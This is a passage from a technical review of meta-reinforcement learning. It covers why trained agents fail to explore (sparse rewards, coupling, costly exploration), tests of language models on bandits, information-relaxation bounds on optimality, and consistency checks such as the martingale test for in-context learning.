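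Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry halfway through a longer game without telling the models. Gemini and Claude regained their earlier scores when they had summaries and some prior information about the game. When they had neither, their scores collapsed after the change.

### When early behaviour earns nothing

The Alchemy agent at least received regular rewards to learn from. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks where an untrained agent rarely receives any. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot has to run forwards in half of them and backwards in the other half. It is rewarded for speed in the right direction, but only once it is more than five units from the start. Until then it receives only a small penalty for effort. The best policy is to run far enough in one direction to see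 whether a reward arrives, and turn round if it doesn't.

Six existing methods scored between −1.1 and −0.1 on this task, while the new method, HyperX, scored 819.6. The six included VariBAD, which learns to estimate a belief about the task and to act on that belief, and RL², which trains a recurrent network on reward alone, so that any beliefs must form in the network's memory.

The researchers gave one agent the exact belief state, which had been almost enough to solve Alchemy, but the agent scored −3.0 here, so inference was not the obstacle. Near the start, the correct belief is that both directions are equally likely, and this agent never learned to go far enough to find out more.

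HyperX pays the agent bonuses during training. One is for unfamiliar combinations of situation and belief. A network $f$ learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network $g$ on every combination $s^+$ the agent has visited, and the bonus is

$$r(s^+) = \|f(s^+) - g(s^+)\|^2,$$

which is large where $f$ has had little practice. Including the belief matters because an agent that has run the wrong way must cross familiar ground again, this time knowing which way to go. With exact beliefs, a bonus for unfamiliar situations alone led to a score of 639, and the bonus for combinations to 824.

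Early in training, an agent's beliefs are meaningless because it is still learning to form them. HyperX therefore adds a second bonus where its predictions of rewards and movements are wrong, which leads the agent to the data it needs. HyperX scored 462 with only the novelty bonus and −0.7 with only the prediction-error bonus. The weights on both bonuses shrink during training so that the finished agent explores only to gain reward.

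Rewarding an agent for prediction errors can mislead it, because a coin flip remains unpredictable however often the agent watches it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) found that rewarding surprise worked poorly in noisy settings. Two alternative curiosity rewards worked better, including in a variant of Alchemy where the agent could choose any stone and potion at every step.

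### When exploration and its use must develop together

Training can also fail even when exploring doesn't lower the agent's score. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where the agent explores for one episode whose rewards don't count and is scored on the episodes that follow. The usual approach trains exploration and exploitation together on the later reward. But exploration doesn't raise that reward until the agent can exploit what it finds, and the agent can't learn to exploit information it hasn't collected.

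In their simplest example, each episode has a single step. In the exploration episode, one action reveals which task the agent faces, and all others reveal nothing. In the next episode, the task determines which action gives a reward of 1. An untrained agent gets little reward even after taking the revealing action, so training assigns that action a low value. If the agent takes the action it values most, except for a random choice with probability $\varepsilon$, it will take the revealing action about once in $|A|/\varepsilon$ episodes, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With eight actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is once in 80 episodes, so the agent has few opportunities to learn what to do with the information.

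In this small example, the agent eventually finds the optimal policy, so the coupling only slows learning. But Liu and colleagues prove that in a family of such problems, the usual approach needs more samples than their method, DREAM, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of exploration steps.

During training, DREAM gives the exploiting policy the task's identity as an input, so that policy can learn before the agent knows how to explore. A penalty pushes it to use as little information about the task as possible. The exploring policy then learns to collect experiences from which a decoder can recover the information that the exploiting policy uses. At test time the task's identity is not provided, so the exploiting policy uses the decoder's output instead.

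In a grid world, the destinations of four buses changed from task to task, and a map showed them. DREAM learned to read the map during exploration and then took the right bus. Two methods that trained exploring and acting together got no more reward than an agent that doesn't explore. Even ideal Thompson sampling was suboptimal, because an agent that acts as if it knew the task has no reason to read the map.

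### When exploring costs reward

The trap is deeper if exploration means giving up a sure reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how it forms in four steps:

1. At the start of training, the agent cannot reliably use what it discovers.
2. Exploring therefore earns less in total than taking the sure reward.
3. Training makes exploration less likely.
4. Without exploration, the agent cannot learn to use discoveries, so it stays where it is.

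They demonstrated this on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other nine give noisy payoffs whose means are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Someone who knew all the means would earn about 149 in total.

Suppose an agent tries each of the nine uncertain arms once and, ignoring the noise, identifies the best one, which pays 1.485 per pull on average. It then returns to that arm on a fraction $r$ of the remaining 91 pulls and otherwise picks randomly among the nine. Exploring beats the sure arm only if

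$$91 \times 1.485 \times r > 100 \times 0.5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > 0.37.$$

An untrained agent falls far short of that, so it learns from its rewards to stop exploring. Norman and Clune also ran a control version in which the first arm gives a reward of 0. The table shows average total rewards.

| Method | First arm pays 0.5 | First arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
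| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |

UCB and Thompson sampling are standard bandit algorithms that need no training. UCB pulls the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus, which is larger for arms it has tried less often. Four of the five RL² runs always pulled the sure arm and earned exactly 50. The same method did well in the control version, although every arm there gives the same reward or less. This is good evidence that the sure reward caused the failure.

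First-Explore, the paper's own method, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy is scored only on the reward the exploiting policy gets next, so reward lost while exploring no longer counts against it. The trained agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then only exploits. The researchers choose that number by testing different values. In the bandit, the agent's reward per pull jumped from near zero to near its maximum after about ten pulls.

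First-Explore also used a different network and training algorithm from RL², so their scores don't isolate the benefit of having two policies. First-Explore led by about 10 points even in the control version, and by about 72 when the first arm gave a reward of 0.5. It isn't guaranteed to find the Bayes-optimal policy, because it switches to exploitation at a fixed time and evaluates exploration only by the next episode. Norman and Clune warn that an exploring policy trained to ignore negative rewards could be dangerous, for example in a real kitchen.

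### Would longer training have helped?

The best evidence that more training doesn't free an agent from this trap comes from another game in the same paper. An agent moves blindly around a grid with hidden objects worth between −4 and 2 points, spread uniformly. It has ten episodes on the same grid. A new object costs 1 point on average, but a third of the objects are positive, with an average value of 1. If the agent returns $n$ times to an object that turned out to be positive, and never to one that was negative, its expected total from a first visit is

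$$-1 + \frac{n}{3}.$$

Exploration therefore pays only if the agent can return more than three times.

RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stand still, and further training did not change this. HyperX moved around early in training, but learned to stay mostly still as its bonuses faded. It did the same in runs one-tenth and ten times the standard length. The three methods finished with average totals between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with 2.0 for First-Explore. When no object had a negative value, the same three methods earned between 7.2 and 9.6.

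The evidence about longer training is weaker for the bandit. RL² was still improving after 10 hours, so Norman and Clune extended its runs to 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore's. They compared several training lengths with HyperX on the grid, but did not do so on the bandit.

HyperX's failure on the grid also shows that bonuses for novelty don't necessarily solve the problem of costly exploration. They can bring an agent to new places, but if it hasn't learned to exploit them by the time the bonuses fade, the losses drive it back. Sparse rewards, coupling and costly exploration can all occur in one task, but they call for different tests and remedies:

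| Cause | Test that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Exact beliefs don't help, but a novelty bonus does | Pay for novelty during training, then phase it out |
| Coupling | Training fails although exploration is free | Teach exploitation on known tasks, then train exploration to supply the information it needs |
| Costly exploration | Training succeeds once exploring costs nothing | Judge exploration only by later reward |

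### Do language models explore enough?

Language models can also explore too little because of what they associate with the names of the options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the runs below, the rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. They labelled the arms with random strings, with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched to the rewards, or with the same words but "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst).

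| Player | Random labels | Matching labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | – | – |

With random labels, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the worst arm. Gemini was more robust, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and the labels were misleading in a way that required knowledge of the world. OLMo sometimes explored too little even without misleading labels. When the story was about farming or clothes, its regret with random labels was 0.47, hardly better than the 0.50 expected from choosing one arm at random and never switching.

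The models also explored much more when all the payoffs were negative. Subtracting 100 from every payoff doesn't change which arm is best, but a player who expects positive payoffs would be disappointed by the first result and have reason to try other arms. Similarly, an option called "Highest" probably is the highest in most of the text these models learned from. Some of this behaviour might therefore be close to optimal under the expectations the models acquired in training. This remains a guess, because Austin and colleagues did not infer those expectations from some of the models' choices and check whether they predicted the others.

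Average regret doesn't show whether a model explores slowly or has stopped picking the best arm. *DORA Explorer* (2026) therefore also reports the share of runs in which a model never picks the best arm during the second half of the run.

Some language models explore well. Sawyer and colleagues also asked models to find an object that gave a reward, when a single feature, such as being blue, determined which objects were rewarded. The models could take only as many steps as an optimal player might need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the optimal player or came very close. When the reward depended on a combination of two features, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near the optimum. All the language models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from these results how well the strongest current models explore.

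### Which premise failed

The optimality argument assumes that optimisation finds the optimal solution, and that premise failed for the meta-trained agents. The Alchemy agent trained on a billion episodes and was tested on the same distribution of chemistries, and the prediction task showed that its network could represent a much better player. The only change the running robot needed was bonuses during training. In the bandit, RL² would presumably have scored over 100 with the weights it learned in the control version, since every arm pays at least as much when the first arm pays 0.5 as it does there.

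However, optimisation failed in different ways. In Alchemy, the agent's experience contained the evidence it needed, but the network didn't learn to interpret that evidence from the reward signal. With sparse rewards, exploration that reduced immediate reward, or coupling, the agent's own behaviour kept the most useful experiences rare or absent, so it had little from which to learn a better policy.

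The premise that the tasks in use come from the training distribution clearly fails for the language models. Nobody trained them specifically on bandits with misleading names, so their regret on those tasks doesn't show that training fell short of its own optimum.

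## Checking against numerical references and bounds

First-Explore's score on the bandit with a sure arm proved that the RL² agents were suboptimal, although nobody had computed the best possible score. One better player under the same rules is enough for that. Showing that an agent is close to optimal takes a limit on what any policy could earn, including policies that nobody has thought of. If $V^\pi$ is the expected reward of the agent's policy, $V^{\pi'}$ that of a rival, $V^*$ the optimum and $U$ such a limit, then

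$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; V^* - V^{\pi} \;\le\; U - V^{\pi}.$$

Finding a better rival raises the lower bound on optimal performance, and proving a tighter limit lowers the upper bound. Rivals that fail to beat an agent don't change the upper bound, no matter how many are tested.

### A bandit with two pulls

Take two coins from the uniform mint as the arms of a bandit. Each pull flips one of them and pays 1 for heads, and there are two pulls. The first earns 1/2 on average. After heads, the estimate for that coin rises to 2/3, so the best player stays with it. After tails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the other coin, still at 1/2, is the better choice. The optimum is therefore

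$$V^* = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{13}{12}.$$

An agent that never switches coins earns 1 on average, 1/12 less than the optimal player. An oracle that is told both biases plays the better coin twice and earns 4/3, because the larger of two uniform numbers averages 2/3. Measured against the oracle, the agent's shortfall appears to be 1/3, four times its true value. The extra 1/4 is reward that even the optimal player misses because it doesn't know the biases. An oracle's score is a valid upper bound, but it is only useful when the optimal player can score almost as well without the oracle's information, as in Alchemy.

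### Charging the oracle for what it knows

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, describe a general way to tighten such limits. They let a player see the future but charge a penalty for using it, a technique called information relaxation. The penalty $z_t$ must average zero for any player who decides only from past observations. The optimal player's expected total is then the same with the penalty as without it. Since the informed player could always copy the optimal one, its best expected total is at least as high:

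$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_t (r_t - z_t)\Big] \;\ge\; V^*.$$

To estimate the left side, one simulates many complete futures, finds the best sequence of actions for each, and averages the results. Each of these problems is usually much easier than the original because the future is known. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) warns that the bound may be quite weak without a penalty.

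*Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) presents a series of penalties for bandits. The table shows them applied to the two-pull game, starting with no penalty.

| What the informed player earns for each pull | Bound |
|---|---|
| The actual payoff, foreseen in full | 53/36 ≈ 1.472 |
| The coin's true bias | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| The estimate of the bias after one flip of that coin | 7/6 ≈ 1.167 |
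| The estimate from the pulls made so far | 9/8 = 1.125 |
| The same, less a charge for foreseeing what a flip will reveal | 13/12 ≈ 1.083 |

The second pull is worth 2/3 if the first shows heads and 1/2 if it shows tails, or 7/12 on average. The charge in the last row is the difference from this average, so the informed player loses 1/12 for choosing a coin that is about to show heads and gains 1/12 for choosing one that is about to show tails. The total is 1/2 − 1/12 + 2/3 for heads and 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/2 for tails. Both equal 13/12, so foreseeing the flip no longer gives the player an advantage.

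This penalty is ideal, but calculating it normally requires the optimal values, which are unknown. Min and colleagues substitute the oracle's values, which happen to give the same penalty in this small game. In general, a substitute gives a valid but looser bound.

They also tested a bandit with five arms, 500 pulls and very different amounts of noise. Their best policy earned 88% of the oracle's reward but 94% of a tighter bound, so about half of its shortfall against the oracle came from lacking the oracle's knowledge. The tightest penalty took too much computation to use there, because the computation for each simulated future grows as the number of pulls raised to the number of arms, and $500^5$ is about $3 \times 10^{13}$.

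### Bounds for learned policies

An agent's own values can also substitute for the optimal ones. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) describes how to estimate the policy's value by simulation, build the penalty from it, and compute the bound. For the agent that never switches, the second pull is worth 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails, so the charge or refund is 1/6. The informed player then gets 7/6 by choosing a coin that is about to show tails, or 1 if neither coin is. The resulting bound is 9/8, so the agent falls short of the optimum by at most 1/8. The true shortfall is 1/12, and the oracle's bound only limits it to 1/3. The optimal policy's values would give a bound of exactly 13/12. A good policy's values can therefore help to show that the policy is good, and a bad policy's values give a loose bound that is still valid.

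Researchers have applied this idea to networks that decide when to stop, for example when to exercise a financial option. In *Deep optimal stopping*, Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen (2018) trained a network for each possible stopping time, simulated the resulting rule to get a lower bound on the optimum, and computed a penalty-based upper bound. The bounds were close in all their examples, including options on up to 500 assets. Standard lattice methods typically work well only up to three dimensions. The usual upper bound requires simulations within simulations to estimate the average that each penalty subtracts. *A deep primal-dual BSDE method for optimal stopping problems* (2024) avoids these nested simulations by training another network whose output supplies the penalty directly.

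Belomestny, Levin and colleagues (2021), in *UVIP*, computed upper bounds for agents trained by standard reinforcement learning methods, on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. They conclude that two agents on the second task are good "but far from optimal". The bounds support the first half of that better than the second. By their own theorem, the distance between an agent's value and the upper bound can be as much as

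$$1 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the agent's largest true shortfall, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 199. A narrow interval proves that an agent is nearly optimal, but a wide one may only mean that the bound is loose.

Their method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. When states are continuous, it computes the bound at sampled states and interpolates between them. The interpolation error shrinks more slowly with added samples as the number of dimensions grows, and in ten dimensions halving it takes about a thousand times as many states.

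Each of these networks learned a single task with fixed rules. For a meta-trained agent, the penalty must also offset the advantage of knowing the task. Making it average zero requires calculating what a player should expect after each history, which requires the posterior over tasks. Without the posterior, the penalty can still offset the advantage of foreseeing chance events within a task, but the bound then never falls below the score of an oracle that knows the task, because the penalty averages zero for that oracle. When the posterior is manageable, hidden information does not prevent tight bounds. Brown and colleagues obtained them for an inventory problem in which the distribution of demand was unknown and kept changing.

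### References that are approximations themselves

With a forecaster, the usual reference is a numerical approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Under log loss, the reference's errors always push in the same direction. If $L$ stands for expected loss,

$$\text{Bayes gap} = (L_{\text{network}} - L_{\text{reference}}) + (L_{\text{reference}} - L_{\text{Bayes}}),$$

and the second bracket is never negative. An imperfect reference therefore makes the network look better than it is. If the reference wins by more than sampling noise, the network has a Bayes gap. A tie shows that the network is nearly optimal only if the second bracket is known to be small, and a clear win for the network proves that the reference has failed.

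A grid replaces the integral over tasks with a sum over evenly spaced tasks. For a coin from the uniform mint that has shown heads, heads, tails, the exact forecast is 0.6, while ten grid points give 0.6020 and twenty give 0.6005. Halving the spacing divides the error by about four, so a third of the difference between the two results, 0.0005, is a good estimate of the error left with twenty points. This works only while the posterior is wide compared with the spacing. After 5,900 heads in 10,000 flips, the twenty-point grid puts nearly all its weight on 0.575, the point nearest to 0.59. It therefore loses about 0.0007 bits on the next forecast, nine times as much as the exact predictor typically loses at that stage because the coin's bias is still uncertain. Doubling the number of points would expose the problem, because the forecast would jump to 0.5875. But two grids can also agree because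 both miss the same narrow peak.

Grids become impossible with many unknowns, and the usual replacement is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program wanders at random among the possible tasks, by rules that make it spend time at each in proportion to its posterior probability, and averages the forecasts along the way. Successive steps resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent draws. If the forecasts vary with standard deviation $s$ and the chain's steps are worth $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent draws, the standard error of the average is

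$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

After heads, heads, tails, $s$ is 0.2. If 10,000 steps are equivalent to only 100 independent draws, the standard error is 0.02, and an error of that size adds 0.0012 bits to the loss. Whether this matters depends on the size of the gap being measured. Feder and Urbanke's tolerance of 0.0034 bits for their sampled averages is much smaller than the gap of about 0.1 bits they measured for two-layer networks on the hidden encoding. It is larger than the gap of 0.0024 bits for their best eight-layer network on the same encoding, but they had an exact sum for that source.

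The formula also assumes that the chain has visited every region with substantial posterior probability. If two very different tasks fit the data equally well and everything between them fits badly, the chain may never cross from one to the other. Its standard error can then be small even though it has sampled only around one of them. Starting several chains far apart often reveals this problem, though they can all miss the same region. The sampler can also be checked against an exact sum on a smaller version of the problem.

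For agents, a common reference is a planner that looks only $H$ steps ahead. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after step $H$ add at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is 7.2 at $H = 20$ and doesn't fall below 0.1 until $H = 104$, so it is often too loose to help. An oracle's score can sometimes give a tighter bound, as it does for Alchemy's ideal observer, which also plans only a short way ahead.

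Researchers can also lengthen the planning horizon until the score stops rising, but the score may level off below the optimum when the benefits of exploration come late. In the grid game from the previous section, visiting an unknown object is worthwhile only if the agent can return to a good one more than three times. Planners that look one, two or three rounds ahead would all stand still and get the same score, even though a planner that looks further ahead could do better.

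### Smaller problems with exact answers

When even a numerical reference is too hard to compute, a simpler version of the task may still have an exact solution. Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on lists of counts, such as the yearly accidents of 512 drivers. Each driver has an underlying accident rate drawn from an unknown distribution, and the network has to estimate every driver's rate. In the full problem, the unknown distribution can take infinitely many forms, and the exact estimate is very hard to compute.

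They therefore trained networks on versions in which the distribution was one of only 2, 5 or 10 fixed candidates. The posterior is then one probability per candidate, and the optimal estimate is the average of the candidates' estimates, weighted by those probabilities. The differences between the networks' estimates and the exact ones were very small compared with the exact estimator's own regret. This comparison makes the networks look somewhat better than they otherwise would, because the researchers ensured a large regret by choosing candidates on which the exact estimator did not do uniformly well.

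A second test on the small versions is more convincing. For inputs longer than those in training, the theory described earlier predicts a fractional posterior with a particular exponent. Cannella and colleagues calculated the exact fractional posterior for many exponents, and the networks' outputs matched it best near the predicted exponent.

None of these networks was trained on the full problem, so the result supports the training recipe more than any particular network. It carries over to the full problem only if the recipe keeps the same design and an adequate budget, and if the feature that makes the full problem hard to solve exactly does not also make it hard to learn. The second condition can easily fail. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers ended very close to the optimum when the encoding was known, but not when they had to infer it. An error that grows as the number of candidates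 rises from 2 to 10 would also be a warning, although a flat trend over so short a range would not be conclusive.

Testing the full network on simple inputs avoids retraining, but the right comparison is still the optimal predictor for the network's own training distribution. That predictor is no easier to compute on simple inputs unless they rule out most of the possible tasks.

### Limits from statistics

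Statisticians have long known limits on how accurately one can estimate a quantity from $N$ observations. For a coin with bias $\theta$, no unbiased estimate has an expected squared error below $\theta(1-\theta)/N$. Efficiency bounds extend this idea to large samples and more complicated problems, such as semiparametric ones. In these, the target may be a single number, such as a treatment's average effect, while the rest of the distribution can have almost any smooth shape.

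Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, trained transformers on simulated datasets labelled with the true value of the target. The posterior mean minimises the training loss, as in the general argument for meta-learning. They prove that this posterior mean reaches the efficiency bound in large samples if the simulated populations are varied enough. The number $K$ of coefficients needed to describe a population has to grow with $N$, though only slowly, and the prior has to be nearly flat on the scale of the sampling error. They also prove that a transformer trained on a number of datasets of order $K^2$, up to logarithmic factors, can achieve the same efficiency.

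Those factors are not small. With five data dimensions and $N = 1{,}000$, the proof's condition contains $(\ln 1000)^{17}$, about $2 \times 10^{14}$. The guarantee also covers most populations drawn from a distribution close enough to the training one, rather than every population. For one fixed population, the sufficient number of datasets is

$$e^{C K^2 \ln N} = N^{CK^2},$$

which is $10^{75}$ for $K = 5$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $C = 1$. The reason is the same as for rare tasks: datasets like those from one particular population hardly ever occur in training. Yan and colleagues also prove that a guarantee covering every network with nearly minimal training loss can't avoid the exponential growth. A particular training run may do far better than that worst case.

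The efficiency bound applies to large samples, so it can't be used to judge the experiments by Yan and colleagues. On a benchmark with 747 children and simulated outcomes, the transformer's mean absolute error was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for another pretrained network and 0.094 for a standard method that reaches the bound in large samples. A network can beat such a method without contradicting the bound, because it can use its prior when data are scarce. Yan and colleagues suspect that this happened here, and that the rival methods' intermediate estimates were poor in small samples.

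For the uniform mint, the limit for unbiased estimates, averaged over coins, is $1/(6N)$. Laplace's rule, which is biased but Bayes-optimal here, has an expected squared error of $1/(6(N+2))$. After three flips these are 0.056 and 0.033, so a network that exactly matched the unbiased limit would have an error 67% above the Bayes-optimal one. After 1,000 flips the difference is 0.2%. Efficiency bounds therefore work well as a reference only for long contexts, whereas meta-learning can help most in short ones.

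### Searching for a better policy

Computing the left side of the inequality at the start of this section requires only a rival policy, and a modified version of the agent is a good first choice. At each decision, a program can try every possible action, simulate the agent's own policy from there on, and pick the action with the highest average score. If this modified agent scores higher than the original, the original was suboptimal. For the agent that never switches in the two-pull game, the search finds that after tails, staying is worth 1/3 and switching is worth 1/2. Changing that one action gives the optimal policy.

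A policy is optimal if no change to a single action would help after any history. In practice, searches examine only the histories that the agent produces, so they can miss the faults described in the previous section. For example, an RL² agent that always pulls the sure arm would gain nothing from pulling another arm once, because its policy would then return to the sure arm. Exploring helps only if later choices change too, so the search has to look several steps ahead or continue with a different policy. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with search depth. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* uses the penalised bounds to decide which branches the search can skip.

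Known properties of the optimal policy can show where a trained network may be suboptimal. In inventory problems with delivery delays, theoretical rules describe how the best order changes with the stock on hand and on its way. According to *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), trained networks performed well but did not follow these rules everywhere. Retraining with a penalty for violations slightly reduced the average reward when the penalty was strong and the delays long, partly because it slowed learning. A violation can thus prove that a policy is suboptimal even if the violation lowers its reward only slightly.

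In a game between two players with opposed interests, the search can be done by training an opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much more its best opponent wins against it than against optimal play. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, loses 0.1 points per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, while optimal play would lose nothing on average. Even very strong programs can be exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), opponents trained against the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings.

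If an opponent trained to beat the network fails to win, that is only weak evidence that the network's strategy is hard to beat, since the opponent's training may have failed. Information relaxation, which *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) applies to games, can give an upper bound on what any opponent could win. Once the network's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary single-player decision problem. The bound is the most that the opponent could win on average if it could see the future but was penalised for using that information.

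### Proofs from the weights

All the scores above come from samples of tasks, so they have statistical error. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) controls that error for networks that learn which measurements to take and when to stop. Every few training epochs, its method freezes the network, tests it on fresh tasks, and certifies it if the results show with enough confidence that it meets a stated accuracy and failure rate. Testing many versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides its total allowance for false certificates among them. The certificate doesn't show that the network takes as few measurements as possible.

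A proof from the weights covers all inputs instead of a sample. The most direct way to get one is to run the network on every possible input. The coin task with 20 flips has about a million possible histories, and running a network on all of them would give its exact Bayes gap, apart from rounding. With 100 flips, there are far too many histories to run.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then looked for proofs of their performance that were shorter than checking every input. Four numbers with 64 possible values each already give 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof relies on an account of how the network works, in which attention concentrates on the largest number and the output layer copies it. The proof groups inputs and calculates the worst case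 for each group. If the right answer still gets the highest score in the worst case, the network is correct on every input in the group.

The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and checked that proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs tended to certify lower accuracy, and more faithful accounts of the network gave tighter bounds. Small irregularities in the weights that no account explains were the main obstacle. A proof must assume that they all reduce accuracy at once, so their worst-case effects add up even if the irregularities largely cancel in the network.

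The time saved has been modest so far. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

In both of these tasks the input determines the right answer, so a proof of 95% accuracy also proves that the network is within five percentage points of the optimum. When outcomes are random, proving that a network is close to optimal requires both an upper limit on its loss and a lower limit on the loss of every predictor. No analysis of the network's weights can supply the lower limit.

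## Checks that need no reference solution

Consistency tests compare a network's forecasts with each other, instead of with the right answers, to check for properties that every Bayesian learner has, whatever its prior. They don't require knowing the lowest loss that a predictor could reach.

### Order and drift

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on its order. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are an example, since heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads. A Bayesian learner that regards its observations as independent draws from one unknown task must treat them this way. It gives a sequence the probability

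$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

and a product stays the same when its factors change places. De Finetti's theorem supplies the converse: any distribution over endless sequences that is exchangeable at every length has this form for some prior. A network with exactly exchangeable forecasts is therefore exactly Bayesian for some task distribution, though not necessarily for the one that trained it.

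Exchangeability implies a second property, which is often easier to test. Suppose a network has seen $n$ observations and generates further ones by sampling from its own forecasts and adding each result to its input. Its average forecast must then stay where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x_{n+k}=z \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n+k-1})\,\big|\,x_1,\dots,x_n\big] = Q(x_{n+1}=z \mid x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The left side is the probability that the network's own distribution gives to $z$ at position $n+k$. If the order of the data doesn't matter, positions $n+k$ and $n+1$ are interchangeable, so the two sides are equal. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It means that seeing data the network generated itself does not, on average, change its predictions.

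Under Laplace's rule, the average forecast after one more generated flip equals the current forecast. After heads, heads, tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. A flip generated with that probability raises the forecast to 2/3 if it lands heads and lowers it to 1/2 if it lands tails, so the average next forecast is (3/5)(2/3) + (2/5)(1/2) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose a network instead forecasts 2/3 after heads, heads, tails but follows Laplace's rule everywhere else. Its average next forecast is 0.611 rather than 0.667, so its forecasts are inconsistent, although the test doesn't show which of them is wrong.

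The test can also reveal smaller faults. The network from an earlier section treats any number of flips as if there were 50. After 90 heads in 100 flips, it forecasts a 0.885 chance of heads, but if it generates another 100 flips, its average forecast falls to about 0.874. With 200 continuations, the standard error is about 0.002, so this drift would be easy to detect.

A network can pass the drift test even if its forecasts depend on the order of the flips. Suppose each new forecast is three quarters of the old one plus one quarter of the latest flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average forecast never drifts. But starting from 1/2, the forecast is 0.469 after heads then tails and 0.531 after tails then heads, so this network cannot be a Bayesian learner of coin biases.

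Both tests apply only where order carries no information. The optimal predictor for the mess3 source fails them because the source's hidden state keeps changing. With the first settings used earlier, the predictor gives a second A a probability of 0.392 after a single A. If it continues the sequence itself, its average forecast for an A drops to 0.366 at the next step and gradually approaches 1/3. This drift is correct, because the first A becomes less informative about the current hidden state as that state changes.

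### Testing language models on their own continuations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the martingale property into a test for language models:

1. Put $n$ observations in the prompt, and say that they are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Let the model generate $m$ more, adding each to the prompt before asking for the next.
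3. Repeat this many times and discard continuations with extreme averages.
4. Compare the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half.
5. Check whether a generated value is related as strongly to distant later values as to the next one.

The experiments used three kinds of synthetic data and six models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. The models generated 200 continuations per setting for the coins and the normal distributions, and 80 for the medical records. The table gives the results from the paper's main text.

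| Data | Observed, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50, then 25 | Mostly passed, except GPT-4 |
| The same coins | 50, then 100 | More frequent failures |
| Normal distribution with mean −1 | 100, then 50 | All clearly failed except GPT-3.5 (GPT-4 not tested) |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 or 100 patients (the paper gives both), then half as many | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

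A model passed if its results fell within the range obtained by applying the same procedure to a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model is needed only to estimate the noise, and its prior hardly matters. In one coin setting, changing from a uniform prior to one strongly favouring tails moved the range by about 0.0001.

Falck and colleagues also measured how much the continuations differed from one another. This spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the task and should shrink as the prompt grows. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian learner, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

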